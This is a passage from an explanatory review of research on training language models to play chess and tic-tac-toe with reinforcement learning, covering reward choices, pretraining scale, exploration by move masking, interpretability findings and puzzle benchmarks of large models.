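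The reasoning scores in the table come from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It judged whether the reasoning was effective, efficient and consistent with the final move, but not whether it was factually correct. In the larger best-move run, the score fell from 5.0 to 2.2 even though the moves became much better. In one example, the model's reasoning discussed moving the king to f2 and then activating the rooks, but its answer was b2b3, a pawn move that the reasoning never mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that such a model has learned to choose moves directly and is weak at putting its reasons into words.

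GRPO doesn't directly correct this, because the reward depends only on the move. The larger best-line run kept its reasoning score, perhaps because its fine-tuning data had taught the model to write out continuations. But in the smaller best-line run, the score fell from 4.2 to 2.4, so this kind of data doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The judge is also imperfect. Its scores for consistency between reasoning and move correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two human raters.

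LoGos has a milder form of the same problem. Strong amateur players reviewed 226 of its answers and found the move correct in 96.5% of them. Only 56% of the answers with a correct move also had a correct explanation.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model's test scores, its reasoning quality, and the share of legal moves among those it mentioned all predicted the results after reinforcement learning. These are again correlations, across about a dozen runs. The larger runs probably make the correlations stronger, because they had both more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

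### The same starting point, different rewards

Tang and colleagues also tested different rewards on the same fine-tuned model, which holds prior knowledge fixed. The binary reward raised the model's accuracy from 40.9% to 48.1%. When they gave partial credit to a wrong move that started or ended on the right square, accuracy reached 41.6% with a credit of 0.2 and fell to 39.3% with a credit of 0.5.

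The choice of reward thus made a difference of almost nine points from the same starting point. But this partial credit is a poor measure of a move's quality, because moving the right piece to the wrong square can lose the game. The experiment therefore shows the harm of a misleading graded reward, and we can't infer from it how well an engine's scores would have worked. The amount of fine-tuning data made a larger difference, about 21 points between 8,000 and 39,000 examples. Model size mattered much less, as an 8-billion-parameter model reached 42.2% after the same fine-tuning, only 1.3 points more than the 4-billion-parameter one.

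Reinforcement learning helped most on easier puzzles. Accuracy rose from 51% to 65% at the beginner level but fell from 26% to 22% at the expert level. Each level had only 100 puzzles, so the fall could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that the explanations they used for fine-tuning were less reliable on hard puzzles, so reinforcement learning started from a weaker model on those puzzles.

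### Predicting the result from pretraining

The most systematic evidence comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which controlled everything its models had learned. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human Lichess games, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained them using GRPO with the strict binary reward described earlier. The GRPO stage covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, with four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

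Within the range they studied, puzzle accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+B\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}).$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy at a reference amount of computation $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in computation. The researchers compared both with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next move in human games outside its training data. Models with a lower loss had a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as $C_{\text{ref}}$ grew. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between $B$ and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

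Reinforcement learning didn't help the weaker models catch up. They started lower, and those trained on fewer games also improved more slowly. The same pattern held in mathematics for a 1-billion-parameter language model tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

The straight line describes a stage when the models were still improving, so it doesn't show their maximum performance. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to estimate that maximum, and there too a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher one. For this smallest model, though, the best share of compute to use on reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

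The main limitation for the question of reward density is that every run used a binary reward. A weak model rarely completes a puzzle, so many of its groups give no training signal. More pretraining could therefore help partly by making more groups informative, and a dense reward might weaken the link between pretraining and the final result. Repeating some of the 36 runs with an engine's scores as the reward would test this, and would take fairly little compute with the smaller models.

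To test the claim that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does, the study also estimated the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the correct move more likely when it was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. The binary reward gives no credit for wrong moves, and these were test puzzles, so the models must have carried over tendencies learned from other positions.

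This mixture also explains why reinforcement learning clearly improved accuracy on a single attempt but, for the larger models, barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Spending computation on more pretraining often raised that chance more than spending the same amount on reinforcement learning.

### Too little exploration

A model may also stop improving because it keeps trying the same moves. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with the method described earlier, which masks moves the model has already tried and samples again, for up to four rounds. Each shortened list of allowed moves forms a new prompt with its own GRPO group. An allowed move earns its expected score as the reward, as in the ordinary GRPO runs, and a move outside the list earns a fixed penalty.

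Masking can have a large effect on exploration. Suppose a model plays one wrong move 90% of the time and the best move 1% of the time. In 32 independent samples, it has about a 27% chance of finding the best move. If masking removes the wrong move after the first eight samples and the model keeps its relative preferences among the other moves, the best move's chance rises to at least 10% per sample. The probability of finding it within four rounds of eight samples is then about 93%. Even for a model that chooses evenly among 30 moves, masking raises the probability from about 66% to 87%.

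With masking, the 3-billion-parameter model did better on puzzles than the 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO. This is hard to explain if prior knowledge alone limits performance, because the smaller model learned more from the same positions without extra chess data before training or a denser reward.

Masking may have worked for reasons other than finding the best move more often. It also makes the model compare inferior moves that it would otherwise seldom play, so training gets more information from the same evaluator. Unlike the ordinary prompt, the masking prompt also described the allowed moves as "often-promising candidates" and included advice to look for checks, captures and threats. A run with the masking prompt but without masking would show how much the advice contributed.

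The models trained with masking also had a lower average centipawn loss in complete games against Stockfish at its weakest skill level. However, these models apparently trained on positions from games against Stockfish, while the ordinary GRPO models trained on the fixed collection. Training on game positions improves full-game play but lowers puzzle accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from the positions rather than from masking. This trade-off also means a plateau on puzzles isn't necessarily a limit on how well a model can learn to play.

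Lack of knowledge and lack of exploration overlap as explanations, because both lower the probability that a group contains the best move. A cold start raises that probability by changing which moves the model tends to generate, and masking raises it by removing alternatives. But masking requires a list of legal moves and an evaluator that can identify the best one, and it can't teach the model to read the board.

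### Changes inside a smaller game

Researchers can check every position in tic-tac-toe, which makes it easier to see what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When forced to use the required answer format, the original models chose a best move between 0.4% and 8% of the time. The trained models did so between 27% and 76% of the time, so they had learned more than the format.

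Nagar and Tan then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into simpler features, to examine how the model separated different kinds of positions. They measured this with an F-statistic, which is larger when groups of positions separate more cleanly along the main axis of the resulting representation. In a middle layer of the best model, the statistic for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 during training. The statistic for the strategic situation, such as whether a player must block a threat, rose only from 82 to 194, and the statistic for board symmetry fell from 26 to 12.

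Nagar and Tan conclude that training changes which of these concepts dominate, without adding or removing information about them. They think the model mainly learns to make better use of facts the prompt already states. The model's behaviour partly supports this. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. It also chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board.

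The statistic is a limited measure of reasoning, because a feature can affect the model's choice without dominating the main axis of a projection. The models are also very small, and Nagar and Tan didn't compare sparse with dense rewards. Still, their results make the signs in the original chess prompts look more important. A model that relies on explicit information would readily learn to choose a move marked as checkmate with either type of reward.

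### How well larger models play

The 25–30% plateau comes from small open models released in 2024, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. Tang and colleagues tested much larger models on their 900 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right first move in 76.7% of them and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 75.4%. On expert-level puzzles, the figures were 31% and 44%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, who required the whole solution. The prompts used by Tang and colleagues also listed every piece's location and the legal moves.

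Size and long reasoning don't guarantee such results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 20.0%, though DeepSeek's answers averaged over 11,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, with about 180 tokens per answer, beat both of them and its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8%. Because the solutions came from Stockfish, the student could learn chess beyond its teacher's ability.

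Small models can fall further behind in complete games. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model did better than gpt-oss-120b on several of their tests but played poorly against o3, which had won an exhibition tournament for language models in August 2025. They suspect their training positions included too few openings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so their puzzle scores probably understate what the strongest general models can do in late 2026.
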